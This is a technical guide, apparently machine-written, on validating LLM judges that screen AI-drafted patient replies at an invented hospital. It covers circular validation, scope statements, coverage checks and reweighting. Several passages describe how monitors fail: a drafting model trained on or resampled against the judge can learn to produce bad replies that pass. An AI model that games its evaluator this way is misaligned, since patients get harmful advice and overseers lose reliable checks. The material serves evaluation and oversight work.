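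A score of 70% on MT-Bench is weak evidence that a judge is reliable, because a much cruder program could score as well. The same score on RM-Bench would be stronger evidence, because the benchmark's designers wrote the answers in three styles and a predictor using only surface features scored only 54.7%. When a supplier quotes a benchmark score, the reviewer should ask what such a predictor would score on the same items.

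### Circular evidence

Each month, the invented hospital's safety committee receives a quality report that combines four of the weekly samples, or 800 unread replies. In the latest report, the reporting judge passed 784 of them, so the committee reads that 98% of unread replies are acceptable, well within the hospital's limit. The quality department adds that the reporting judge agreed with the gate judge in 98% of cases.

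The second figure adds no evidence because it only repeats the first. The sample contains only replies that the gate judge passed, so the two judges agree whenever the reporting judge passes a reply, which it did 784 times. Because the judges share an LLM, the reporting judge may catch only 35% of the bad replies that get past the gate, as in the earlier example. If so, and if all 16 of its flags are right, the sample contained about 46 bad replies, or 5.7%, which is over the 5% limit.

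Evidence is circular when someone validates a model with labels from another model, or from the same one, and nothing outside the models has established which labels are right. To detect this, the reviewer asks who or what produced each set of labels. If a model produced them, the reviewer asks where the labels used to validate that model came from, and continues tracing the chain in this way. Every chain must end in qualified people who judged the items themselves, or in observed outcomes. If a chain ends in a model or returns to one already in it, the evaluator is unverified, however many models agree.

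The chain of evidence behind the monthly report runs from the reporting judge to the gate judge, and from there to the clinicians who labelled the supplier's 500 drafts. It breaks at the first link, because nobody has compared the reporting judge with a clinician. The supplier compared the clinicians' labels only with the verdicts the gate judge gave under its own prompt. To repair the chain, clinicians would have to read some of the sampled replies themselves, without seeing either judge's verdict.

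When people check an evaluator's work, seeing its verdict can influence their own. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify other models' data analysis mistakes, then had people check the labels. The checkers agreed with the model on 81.5% of 200 cases where they could not see its label, and on 89% of another 200 where they saw the label and the evidence for it. Because the two samples contained different cases, the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the labels influenced people, but the blind figure is the safer one to record.

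Models can also influence a test by affecting which items it includes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven LLM judges on pairs of answers, one of which contained a planted error. Most judges scored above 90% on most measures, so the researchers built a harder set from 245 items that at least one of the seven had got wrong. Because this selection depended on the judges being tested, they also made a second hard set of 139 items without using the judges' errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 11 points better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at spotting omissions on the first set but three points worse on the second. The second set was still not fully independent of the judges, because Gemini 2.5 Pro prepared it and was also one of the seven.

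Human labelling takes time, but the edit study by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of what it adds. A model made small edits to scientific claims, some meant to make a claim go further than its evidence and others meant to preserve its meaning. A second model checked the edits, and three people then labelled all 478 pairs. In the first group, a majority of the labellers agreed with the intended effect for only 246 of 288 edits. In the second, the researchers had to drop 92 of 190 edits because people could not agree on whether extra wording had changed the claim. In an early batch, the model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which does change a claim. Without human labels, the study would have counted those edits as harmless and marked down any judge that noticed them.

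The people must also be qualified to answer the question. A nurse can say whether a message is urgent, but only a clinician who reads Spanish can judge a Spanish draft.

When the right answer is an observable event, outcomes can replace people's opinions as evidence. Usami and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of short computer programs and determined which were correct by running them on all 51,960 permitted inputs. A hospital can observe outcomes too, such as a patient returning with a worse infection after a reply told them to wait. But these outcomes arrive late and may not reveal bad advice that happened to do no harm, so the hospital can't rely on them alone.

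### Why agreement with people does not prove validity

Suppose the chain does end in clinicians, and the judge agrees with them 95% of the time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni et al.) calls this convergent validity, meaning that a new measure correlates with one that people already accept. This agreement is useful, but its value depends on how good the accepted measure is.

Researchers often validate LLM judges against SummEval, a set of news summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. In three later papers, researchers gave their judges other scales or had them assess one summary at a time. One prompt didn't define fluency, and another confused it with "disfluency", a term for disordered speech. With these differences, even when a judge's scores correlate with the human ratings, it is hard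 to say what both are measuring.

The hospital could make the same mistake by asking clinicians whether each draft is "acceptable" without defining the word. Some would reject a curt reply, while others would reject only a dangerous one. A judge that had learned to recognise curtness might then match their ratings quite often.

The wider question is construct validity, which is whether an instrument measures what its users say it measures. An LLM judge may agree with people because it responds to the same qualities they do, or because it relies on something that usually accompanies those qualities. Agreement on ordinary cases can't show which explanation is right. A better test is to change one thing in an answer and see whether the verdict changes, as Chen and colleagues did with the edits that passed their human check.

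Researchers asked seven judges for a graded score on each claim. They set the pass mark themselves so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after a harmless edit, then counted how many verdicts changed when they should have.

| Edit to the claim | Should the verdict change? | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |
| More or less formal wording | No | 5.3% |
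| Clauses in another order | No | 8.4% |
| Stronger quantity word | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extension to another field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removal of a stated condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Removal of a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |

On average, the seven judges' judgments stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of meaningful ones, ranging from 9% for the worst judge to 56% for the best. Testing only harmless edits would have made all seven look reliable.

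Replies to patients depend on the same small words. Deleting "unless you have kidney disease" can make a draft dangerous, and a judge that misses most such deletions offers little protection. The figures may not carry over directly, because the claims were scientific and all seven judges were small or low-cost models. A stronger judge might do better. The researchers also note that a judge may notice a change but give the same verdict if the available verdicts are too coarse.

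Usami and colleagues tested for the same problem by showing judges two identical answers, for which the only correct verdict is a tie. In their main study, they tried two models, each under neutral and strict instructions, and none of the four combinations ever preferred one copy to the other in 102 attempts. A judge that called everything a tie would have the same record, so they also gave the judges pairs in which one answer was better, and required good evidence that a judge chose it at least 75% of the time. Both models met this standard under neutral instructions but failed it under strict ones.

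One failure was very narrow and amounts to a lack of proof. The other was clear, but whether it matters depends on how ties are handled. Under strict instructions, that model's ties rose from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons, while its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. If every tie went to a clinician, a hospital might well prefer the strict instructions.

Good overall accuracy can also hide one kind of error. Li and colleagues divided each judge's performance into eight conditions, which they call a conditional accuracy profile. Four concern the type of error in the worse answer: an invented fact, reversed logic, a claim that goes too far, or an omission. Three concern whether a correct verdict survives a change in style, length or the order of the answers. The last concerns the judge's explanation. These are some results from the 139 items chosen without using the judges' errors:

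| Judge | All items | Omissions only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 51.7% |

The judges chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%. On omissions, the judge with the best overall score fell below 50%, and the one with the worst, GPT-4o-mini, was slightly above it. The overall score was therefore a bad guide to how well a judge caught omissions. There were only 30 omission items, and the two judges' margins of error overlap, so this isn't evidence that GPT-4o-mini is the better choice for catching them. The researchers used six benchmarks, and only the one they built could measure omissions, so a supplier's score on any of the other five doesn't show whether its judge would notice a missing warning.

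When a judge gives separate scores for different criteria, including safety, those scores can be less independent than they look. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges that scored answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the scores had a correlation above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be genuine, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. But the five scores also left between 26% and 90% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained, depending on the judge and its settings. Turning the verdicts into a ranking with a method borrowed from chess ratings hid this uncertainty and made the results look almost perfectly orderly.

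### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

Many LLM judges give a written reason with each verdict, but the reason may not reflect how the judge reached the verdict. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested this by repeating the same checks. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements from invented staff records. The same four models then judged whether each text followed its instructions, 90 times per text.

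The verdicts were the same more than 99% of the time. To compare the reasons, Shergadwala extracted the central fact or assertion from each, grouped those that matched, and measured the share of runs in the largest group. That share was 19% when the judge checked whether a review stayed within 200 words. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. The share ranged from 35% to 83% for matters of taste, such as whether a statement sounded motivating, and was usually above 90% when the judge only had to find particular items, such as project examples.

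A low figure doesn't always mean that a judge gave a false reason. If a judge reports two different word counts for one text, at least one must be wrong. But a judge that cites "lead" in one run and "transform" in another as examples of active language may be right both times. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, so it doesn't establish how many of the consistent verdicts were wrong.

The hospital therefore can't substitute a judge's explanation for a test. If the gate judge writes that it checked a dose, that isn't evidence that it did. Shergadwala advises using ordinary code for anything a program can verify and keeping LLM judges for questions of meaning. The hospital could use code instead of the judge to check word limits and whether an emergency phone number is present.

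### What LLM judges do well

LLM judges can still be worth using. If a clinician needed two minutes to check each of the 8,400 replies that the hypothetical hospital expects to send unread every week, the checking would take 280 hours, or seven full-time staff. Chehbouni and colleagues, who are critical of LLM judges, list scale and low cost among the main reasons researchers give for using them. A judge can also be more consistent than a group of people. In the edit study, any two of the three human annotators agreed on 85% of items on average, while Shergadwala's judges almost always repeated their own verdicts. A consistent judge can still be wrong, but its errors are easier to find and measure.

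Some validations are also very good. Usami and colleagues tested three judges on the computer programs, which were simple but had indisputable ground truth. All three passed both the identical-answer test and the test of choosing the better program, even under strict instructions.

*LongDS-Bench* is closer to everyday use. Xu and colleagues gave each of five models 2,225 data analysis questions, producing over 11,000 answers. An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference answer produced by running code. In a blind audit, people agreed with the judge 93.11% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. Having people mark everything would have cost far more, probably for little gain in accuracy.

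Such a result justifies using that judge, with that prompt, to decide whether an answer to this kind of question matches a reference. It gives the hospital little reason to trust its gate judge, which has to assess whether the advice in a draft is safe and has no reference reply to compare the draft with.

Even within the benchmark, the audit supports some conclusions better than others. The best model scored 48% and the judge disagreed with people on about 7% of answers, so it is safe to say that the questions were hard for every model. Two of the models scored 43.5% and 41.6%, close enough that their order could change if the judge's errors raised one score more than the other. The judge was also one of the five models under test. Its last-place score doesn't suggest bias towards its own answers, but the researchers would have to report agreement separately for each model to rule that out.

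Assessments of LLM judges differ partly because the judges have been tested on different tasks. They have done best when there is a reference answer or a fact to check, and worst when they have to notice a small change in meaning or rate several qualities separately. Screening medical replies is more like the second kind of task, so good results on the first kind should count for little there.

### Documenting a judge with LLJ Cards

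Much of this tracing would be quicker if developers documented how they had built and tested a judge. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for documenting an LLM used as a judge, or "LLJ". The format has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial stage, the finished pipeline and the evaluation of the judge itself.

The cards are meant for researchers as well as companies, and a hospital can skip some questions at first, such as the cost of the computing. A reviewer with little time needs these most:

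| What the cards ask | What the answer helps a reviewer decide |
|---|---|
| What are the evaluation criteria, and how did you validate them? | Whether the judge and the people who checked it were answering the same question |
| Which models, prompts and settings did you test? | Whether the tested judge is the one in use |
| How did you create the test set, and does it include hard cases? | Whether models chose or labelled the items |
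| Which measures, benchmarks and baselines did you use? | What the percentage means, and whether a crude predictor could match it |
| Do you present results that are not aggregated? | Whether an average hides a weak spot |

The reviewer should add questions about who labelled the test items, whether those people could see the judge's verdicts, and who ran the test, because none of the 45 existing questions directly covers these points. Without those answers, a developer could complete every card for a judge whose evidence is circular. As with a model card, the reviewer still has to check the developer's answers.

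The supplier of the hospital's gate judge can answer most of these questions well. But its test report does not give separate results for the 20 drafts about children, so a reviewer who sees only the totals cannot tell whether the judge correctly assessed any of the bad drafts in that group.

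## Stating the conditions under which the evidence holds

A test report describes what a supplier did on one occasion. Before relying on the supplier's counts for its gate judge, the hypothetical hospital needs to know how far its own use can differ from the test while the counts still apply. The hospital records this limit in a validity scope statement.

To write a statement of conditions, a reviewer identifies each fact in the test report that might change the error rates if it were different, and restates it as a condition. For example, "All 500 drafts were in English" becomes "the message and the draft are in English". The statement has eight parts: the types and ranges of input, the people the inputs come from, the system whose outputs the evaluator judges, the evaluator's version, its prompt and threshold, the information it receives, how it is used, and the date of the test.

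Each condition needs a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. "Routine messages only" fails, because two nurses could disagree about what is routine. The test also shouldn't depend on another unverified model. If the hospital used a trained classifier to detect Spanish, it would have to list and test a seventh learned evaluator. A short program that counts common Spanish words is cruder, but staff can predict what it will do.

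Each condition also needs a response, agreed in advance, for when it no longer holds. When a single message falls outside the scope, a clinician can read that draft. When the supplier replaces the judge, the counts no longer apply to any message, so the hospital has to stop sending replies that nobody has read until someone repeats the test. If nobody has written this down, busy staff who discover the change may well leave the gate running.

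### Precedents in driving, aviation and chemistry

Engineers who build self-driving cars write down an operational design domain, the conditions for which they designed the system. The standard definition, which Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) quote in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, covers weather, place, time of day and road features. The main thing a reviewer can borrow from their example, an automated parking system, is the use of units. They measure fog by visibility in metres and rain in centimetres per hour.

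Conditions can also depend on one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the range of each parameter from the relationships between parameters, such as how a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. Suppose a supplier tested a judge on long drafts about adults but only short drafts about children. Separate limits on age and length would allow a long draft about a child, although the test included none.

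Aviation engineers give each part of a system its own domain, meaning the conditions it is designed to operate in. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes how they divide the conditions for the whole product among its subsystems, including those that use machine learning. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) applies the idea to a component that estimates how far to trust a model, and gives that component a separate domain from the model's. Similarly, a drafting LLM's ability to write good Spanish is not evidence that the judge can check Spanish.

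The domain should also include how often different inputs occur. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) treats these frequencies as a key part of defining the domain, because a list of permitted inputs alone does not determine the error rate.

Some suppliers develop car components without knowing where they will be used. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". Its developer writes down what it assumes about the car, for instance that another part will cut the power soon after a fault. The car maker then checks each assumption against the real car. If one is false, the car maker has to change something or show that the difference is harmless. The same division of work makes sense for LLM judges, since the supplier knows how the judge was tested and the hospital knows its patients.

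*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes formal contracts of this kind for systems that act through LLMs. Under these contracts, a system that runs outside its certified domain loses every later guarantee, even if it can physically do the task. For example, a robot might be able to steer through a crowded hospital corridor but not be allowed there at certain hours.

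Chemists apply the check to each individual case. They use models to predict from a chemical's structure whether it is dangerous, and the models may fail on unfamiliar structures. The OECD (2023), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes "a defined domain of applicability" in its checklist for such models. It has separate principles for single predictions, because a valid model can still give an invalid result. According to the European legal text in REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*, a prediction may replace a test only if the substance falls within the model's applicability domain, among other conditions. A hospital could similarly let the judge's verdict replace a clinician's reading only for messages inside the scope.

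### Deriving conditions from data

Experts usually write these conditions by hand, and the relationships between parameters are the hardest part. Christensen and colleagues propose to derive the domain from recorded cases instead. Each case known to be inside the domain becomes a point, and each point gives its surroundings an affinity between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. For a new case, the method combines its affinities *α* to all *N* points:

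affinity = 1 − (1 − *α*₁) × (1 − *α*₂) × … × (1 − *α*ₙ)

A new case with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two points, and none to the rest, scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. It counts as inside if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using cases they held back, so that it wrongly excludes only an agreed share. If they also have cases known to be outside, the method shrinks the reach of nearby points until those cases score low enough. The method can then exclude a gap in the middle of the data, which a boundary drawn around the outermost points would include.

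A reviewer could apply this method to the supplier's 500 drafts, using patient age and draft length as coordinates. The result would show where the supplier had test cases, which is useful, but it wouldn't show where the judge was right. It also wouldn't show how often similar drafts occurred, because the method merges near-identical records. Most of what matters in a message has no obvious numerical measure. Another model could turn the text into numbers, but then someone would have to establish where that model works. Christensen and colleagues leave learned detectors out of their comparison for this reason.

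Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their parking system's limits by training decision trees, which produce if-then rules, on simulated runs. For example, under these rules the limit is 43.79 km/h in certain light and weather. But some of the rules look odd. Using the paper's units, two rules for faster driving in heavy rain include visibility up to about 2.6 km in the domain but exclude better visibility. This may be an accident of the simulations, and it is a good reason for an expert to review learned conditions before anyone adopts them.

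### The system whose outputs the evaluator judges

An evaluator's error rates can change when the system it judges changes, even if the evaluator stays the same. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined programs that 17 models had written for the same set of problems. A large set of software tests had identified the wrong programs. A smaller, basic set accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o.

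Those checks were ordinary code, but Iyengar found a similar pattern in learned scorers. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a larger Llama model more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. The pattern disappeared when he reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A reviewer should therefore expect to measure the evaluator again, and perhaps change its pass mark, whenever the model writing the answers changes.

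Other components can have the same effect. If the supplier ran its test without the hospital's guardrail, the 50 bad drafts may have included obvious ones that the guardrail would have caught, and the judge may do worse on the subtler ones that get past it.

### The information the judge receives

No judge can reliably detect a contradiction with a document it has not received. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured the effect of this limitation on seven public datasets by having judges assess the same outputs under the same prompt, once with the material the output had to respect and once without it.

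In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it retrieved did not give the cost. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also received the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price range.

The clearest figures come from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Supplying the document improved accuracy far more than paying for a better model, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

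Giving the judge extra material did not always help. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the source article raised the share of sound sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%, probably because a good summary can include things that another good summary omits. On questions with a single right answer, a reference improved the judge's accuracy. In another test, the judge found 98% as many errors using only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, as it did using the full text, with a few more false alarms. A scope statement therefore has to specify which material the judge receives and how the system selects it.

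Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance, but only 32 of the 81 they tested met the numerical threshold, and most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed. The advantage of supplying the source is better supported. It appeared in all 11 parts of the 1,100-claim set, with human labels as ground truth.

The invented hospital's judge receives the patient's message and the draft, as it did in the supplier's test. It doesn't receive the five guidance passages that the LLM used to write the draft, so it may not detect when a draft contradicts the hospital's guidance, for example by giving the wrong fasting time before a blood test. Giving the judge those passages would probably help, but the supplier's counts would then no longer apply.

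### Why the manner of use is a condition

Suppose a manager wants to save clinicians' time by having the LLM try again after each rejection, up to five attempts in all, instead of sending the rejected draft straight to a clinician. The judge rejects 70% of bad drafts. If the LLM writes only bad drafts for a message and the judge's errors are independent, the judge has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of rejecting all five. A bad reply then has about an 83% chance of reaching the patient, compared with 30% for a single attempt.

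The effect on the hospital's 5% limit depends on how the bad drafts are spread. Suppose 10% of drafts are bad, as in the supplier's test, and that they all concern the same 1,000 of the week's 10,000 messages:

| | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies sent unread | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Bad replies sent unread | 300 | 832 |
| Bad share of replies sent unread | 3.6% | 8.5% |

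The hospital would exceed its limit with the same judge, the same LLM and the same patients. If every draft on every message had the same 10% chance of being bad, however, the share would stay at 3.6%. A formula from Iyengar explains why. For *N* attempts, the chance of sending a good reply is:

(*a* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

Here *a* is the chance that a draft is good and passes, 0.81, and *s* is the chance that any draft passes, 0.84. More attempts make it more likely that a draft is released, but the share of released drafts that are good stays at *a* ÷ *s*, or 96.4%.

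Real messages probably fall between these extremes, with some much harder than others. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern in programming tasks. Models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, and wrong answers were more likely to be accepted on the hard ones that remained. When wrong answers carried a penalty, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

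The judge's errors are unlikely to be independent either. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight LLM judges. If every new draft repeated the same mistake and got the same verdict, the 83% figure would fall to 30%. But if the LLM received the judge's objections, it might learn to avoid those objections without correcting the advice, and the figure could exceed 83%.

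Feedback can also make good answers worse. Kumar and colleagues had models revise 1,080 responses, then used a program to check 1,664 requirements, such as length and format. These are the shares of requirements met:

| What the model received | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% |
| Comments from a judge that had only the response | 70% |
| No comments, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
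| Comments from a judge that also had the requirements | 88% |

On a smaller set, three rounds of comments from the judge that was given only the response lowered the share from 85% to 68%. Hiding the whole task from a judge is an extreme case, but hiding only the requirements still lowered it by 8 points in one round. Even the judge that was given the requirements did barely better than a bare instruction to revise, so evidence that a judge is useful for filtering responses is only weak evidence that its comments are useful for revising them.

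Another use is to generate several drafts and send the one with the highest score. Iyengar shows that the result then depends on how often the judge is right about the drafts it scores highest. The supplier's counts give only an average over all the drafts that passed.

The longest-lasting form of this problem comes from training. Dietz describes how it could develop in search systems. Researchers validate a judge on existing systems, which don't use LLM judges as components. Encouraged by the good result, developers use the judge to reorder results, filter training data or train new systems. These uses can bring real gains, as when reordering results with one such judge improved several entries to a 2024 search evaluation, according to human markers. But the new systems increasingly produce results that the judge scores highly, so they no longer resemble the systems on which researchers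 validated it. Its earlier agreement with people then gives little support for its scores, and developers may adopt a worse system because the judge scores it higher.

Dietz doubts that panels of judges or varied prompts can solve this, because developers can build those into their systems too. She recommends fresh human judgments in every evaluation cycle. Her paper is an argument about leaderboards rather than an experiment, but it also applies to a gate. If the hospital's supplier trained the drafting LLM on the gate judge's verdicts, the LLM could learn to write bad drafts that pass, and the 500 test drafts would contain few like them.

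### The scope statement for the gate judge

The full statement for the invented hospital's judge looks like this:

| Part | Condition | How the hospital checks it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input types and ranges | Message and draft in English; no photo; draft of 30 to 300 words, as in the test | A program counts Spanish words, attachments and draft length | A clinician reads the draft |
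| Population | Patient aged 18 or over | Date of birth on the chart | A clinician reads the draft |
| System judged | Same drafting LLM, drafting prompt and guardrail setting as in the test | Compare the nightly log with the supplier's test record | Stop unread replies and retest |
| Evaluator version | Same version as in the test | Compare the nightly log with the test record | Stop unread replies and retest |
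| Prompt and threshold | Same judging prompt and pass mark as in the test | Compare the hash of the prompt, and the pass mark | Stop unread replies and retest |
| Information received | The patient's message and the draft, and nothing else | Compare the fields in each logged request with the test record | Stop unread replies and retest |
| Manner of use | One draft and one verdict per message; nobody uses the verdicts to select, rewrite or train | Count drafts and verdicts per message; get the supplier's written confirmation on training | Stop unread replies and retest |
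| Date | Test no more than 12 months old | Date on the test report | Stop unread replies and retest |

The statement leaves out children because the supplier gave no separate results for them. The 12-month deadline is a judgment call. Medical advice and patients' questions change gradually, so the deadline requires someone to review the evidence even when no other condition has failed.

The hospital cannot yet check every row, because the supplier hasn't confirmed the judging prompt or said whether the 500 drafts had been through the guardrail. The safe rule is to treat a condition that nobody can check as failed. Until the supplier answers, its test doesn't justify sending any reply unread.

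### Whether language can have limits

A sceptic could object that this works for roads but not for language. We can measure visibility in fog in metres, but no instrument measures how vaguely a patient describes a pain. Two messages can both be in English, about adults and 80 words long, even though one asks about parking and the other describes a stroke.

Setting limits for text is more like setting them for roads than it seems. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, but engineers still find it useful to state the limits they can. Some limits on text are just as definite. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives the example of a language model that tracks a coin through a written story. Its domain covers stories with at most two flips, which anyone can check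 by counting.

Narrowing the task also helps. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that general models are so hard to assess because they lack a defined domain, and proposes a separate risk assessment for each use. Her categories include the application, the users and characteristics such as age and language. She notes that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, not aircraft in general. Some questions reach beyond any one setting, such as whether a model could evade human control, an example McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) give in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. The hospital's question concerns only one judge, one task and one group of patients.

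Conditions as crude as language, age and photos are enough to place 30% of the hospital's messages outside the supplier's evidence, and checking them requires no theory of meaning. The objection still applies to the other 70%, because a message can meet every condition and describe a problem that never came up in the test. Being within the scope therefore doesn't show that the judge is right.

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* suggests collecting examples that fall inside, outside and on the border of the written limits, and using them to clarify those limits. At the hospital, borderline examples might include an English message that quotes a Spanish medicine label, or a mother who asks about her baby from her own account. The mother's question would pass the age check because the chart has her date of birth. Clinicians can decide in advance which side each example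 falls on, and treat those they can't agree on as outside.

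## Checking whether the evidence covers the real inputs

The scope statement sets the conditions under which the supplier's counts apply to the invented hospital's gate judge. The reviewer now has to find out how many real messages meet those conditions and how closely the real mix resembles the 500 drafts in the test. The running system won't report either automatically. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that when a safety classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, there is no error signal unless someone supplies the correct labels, so periodic checks may take days or weeks to find the problem.

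### Drawing a fair sample

If a plain program can detect a feature, it can count that feature in every message, so the reviewer doesn't need a sample. A program can count the hospital's four groups this way using only the attachments, a list of common Spanish words and the date of birth on the chart. The reviewer does need a sample for features that a person has to identify by reading the message, such as the patient's reason for writing.

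The sample should span a full year if the logs go back that far. Patients ask about flu in winter and insect bites in summer, so the latest 500 messages would be misleading. It is better to draw a few messages at random from every week, including nights and holidays.

A random sample can easily miss rare events. Suppose that 20 of the hospital's 10,000 weekly messages are from English-speaking adults on chemotherapy who report a fever, which can be an emergency. A random sample of 500 would contain one such message on average, and would have a 37% chance (0.998⁵⁰⁰) of containing none. The reviewer should therefore search for extra examples, using the medication list and words such as "temperature", and give each one less weight when making estimates about all messages. The supplier's test may well have the same gap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous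 Systems* (2025) gives reasons why a class may be missing from test data, including that its cases are too expensive, too dangerous or too infrequent to collect.

If privacy rules stop an outside reviewer from reading messages, the hospital can run the counting program itself and release only totals, and clinicians who already have access can read the messages. Removing names and dates protects patients, but it can also remove the ages used to group messages, so the hospital should assign the groups first. It should also count the messages it leaves out and tell the reviewer. For example, if most of the patients who refuse to let anyone reuse their messages are psychiatric patients, the sample will contain too few psychiatric questions.

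Some cases disappear before anyone logs them. The hospital never receives the drafts that its guardrail flags, so it cannot sample the guardrail's real inputs without the supplier's help. The missing drafts don't bias a sample of the gate judge's inputs, because the gate judge never receives them either. The 200 replies that go to the reporting judge each week come only from drafts that the gate passed, so they aren't a fair sample of what the gate receives. A simple check for missing messages is to compare the number that patients submitted with the number in the log. If the portal silently rejects large photos, for example, the log will understate the share of messages with photos.

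A hospital has no logs of drafts before launch, but it usually has years of messages that patients sent to clinicians. It can also run the new system in shadow mode, producing drafts and verdicts for live messages without sending any. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that the payment company Adyen runs "ghost" models this way. Patients may write differently once replies arrive within seconds, so the hospital should repeat the count after launch.

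An organisation with no messages has to assume a mix. For aircraft systems, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends using real data where they exist. The next choices, in order, are representative simulations, a statistical assumption with a physical reason behind it, and expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, engineers mark the parameter as undefined. They also record the source of each assumed distribution, which lets a later reviewer replace a guess with data.

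### The hospital's coverage table

A coverage table sets the real inputs beside the test cases, one stratum to a row:

| Group | Real messages a week | Share of real messages | Drafts in the supplier's test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, about an adult | 7,000 | 70% | 480 | Substantial |
| English, about a child | 1,200 | 12% | 20 | Thin, with no separate results |
| Spanish | 1,300 | 13% | 0 | None |
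| With a photo | 500 | 5% | 0 | None |

The hospital has no evidence for 18% of the real messages, and its evidence for another 12% comes from 20 drafts. The scope statement already sends all three of these groups to clinicians. Together they make up 3,000 messages a week, which take 100 hours to read at two minutes each, so the hospital has a good reason to pay for more evidence.

### Reweighting the supplier's test

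Some test drafts cover 82% of the real messages, but in the wrong proportions. Children account for 4% of the test and for 12 ÷ 82, or 14.6%, of the real messages in the two English groups. The reviewer can correct this by giving each draft a weight, equal to its group's real share divided by its share of the test:

- adult drafts: (70 ÷ 82) ÷ (480 ÷ 500) = 0.889
- child drafts: (12 ÷ 82) ÷ (20 ÷ 500) = 3.659

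Each child draft now counts about four times as much as an adult one, so the result depends heavily on 20 drafts. The effective sample size measures the cost. If *n* independent results have the same variance *σ*², their plain average has a variance of *σ*² ÷ *n*. A weighted average has a variance of *σ*² × (sum of squared weights) ÷ (sum of weights)². Setting the two equal gives the number of unweighted drafts that would be equally informative:

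effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The 500 weights add up to 500 and their squares add up to about 647, so the effective sample size is 500² ÷ 647, or about 386. Reweighting has reduced the effective sample size by about 114 drafts.

Reweighting is worthwhile if the groups differ enough. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares road tests of self-driving cars, shows that in large samples reweighting reduces the total error when the square of the bias it removes is greater than the variance it adds. With about 90% of drafts acceptable, reweighting would reduce the hospital's error if the rates for children and adults differed by more than roughly seven percentage points. For a smaller difference, the plain average would probably be more accurate.

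The hospital can calculate the weights but can't use them yet, because the supplier has not said how many of the 50 unacceptable drafts were about children. The reweighted share of acceptable drafts could be anywhere from 80.0%, if all 20 drafts about children were unacceptable, to 91.1%, if none were.

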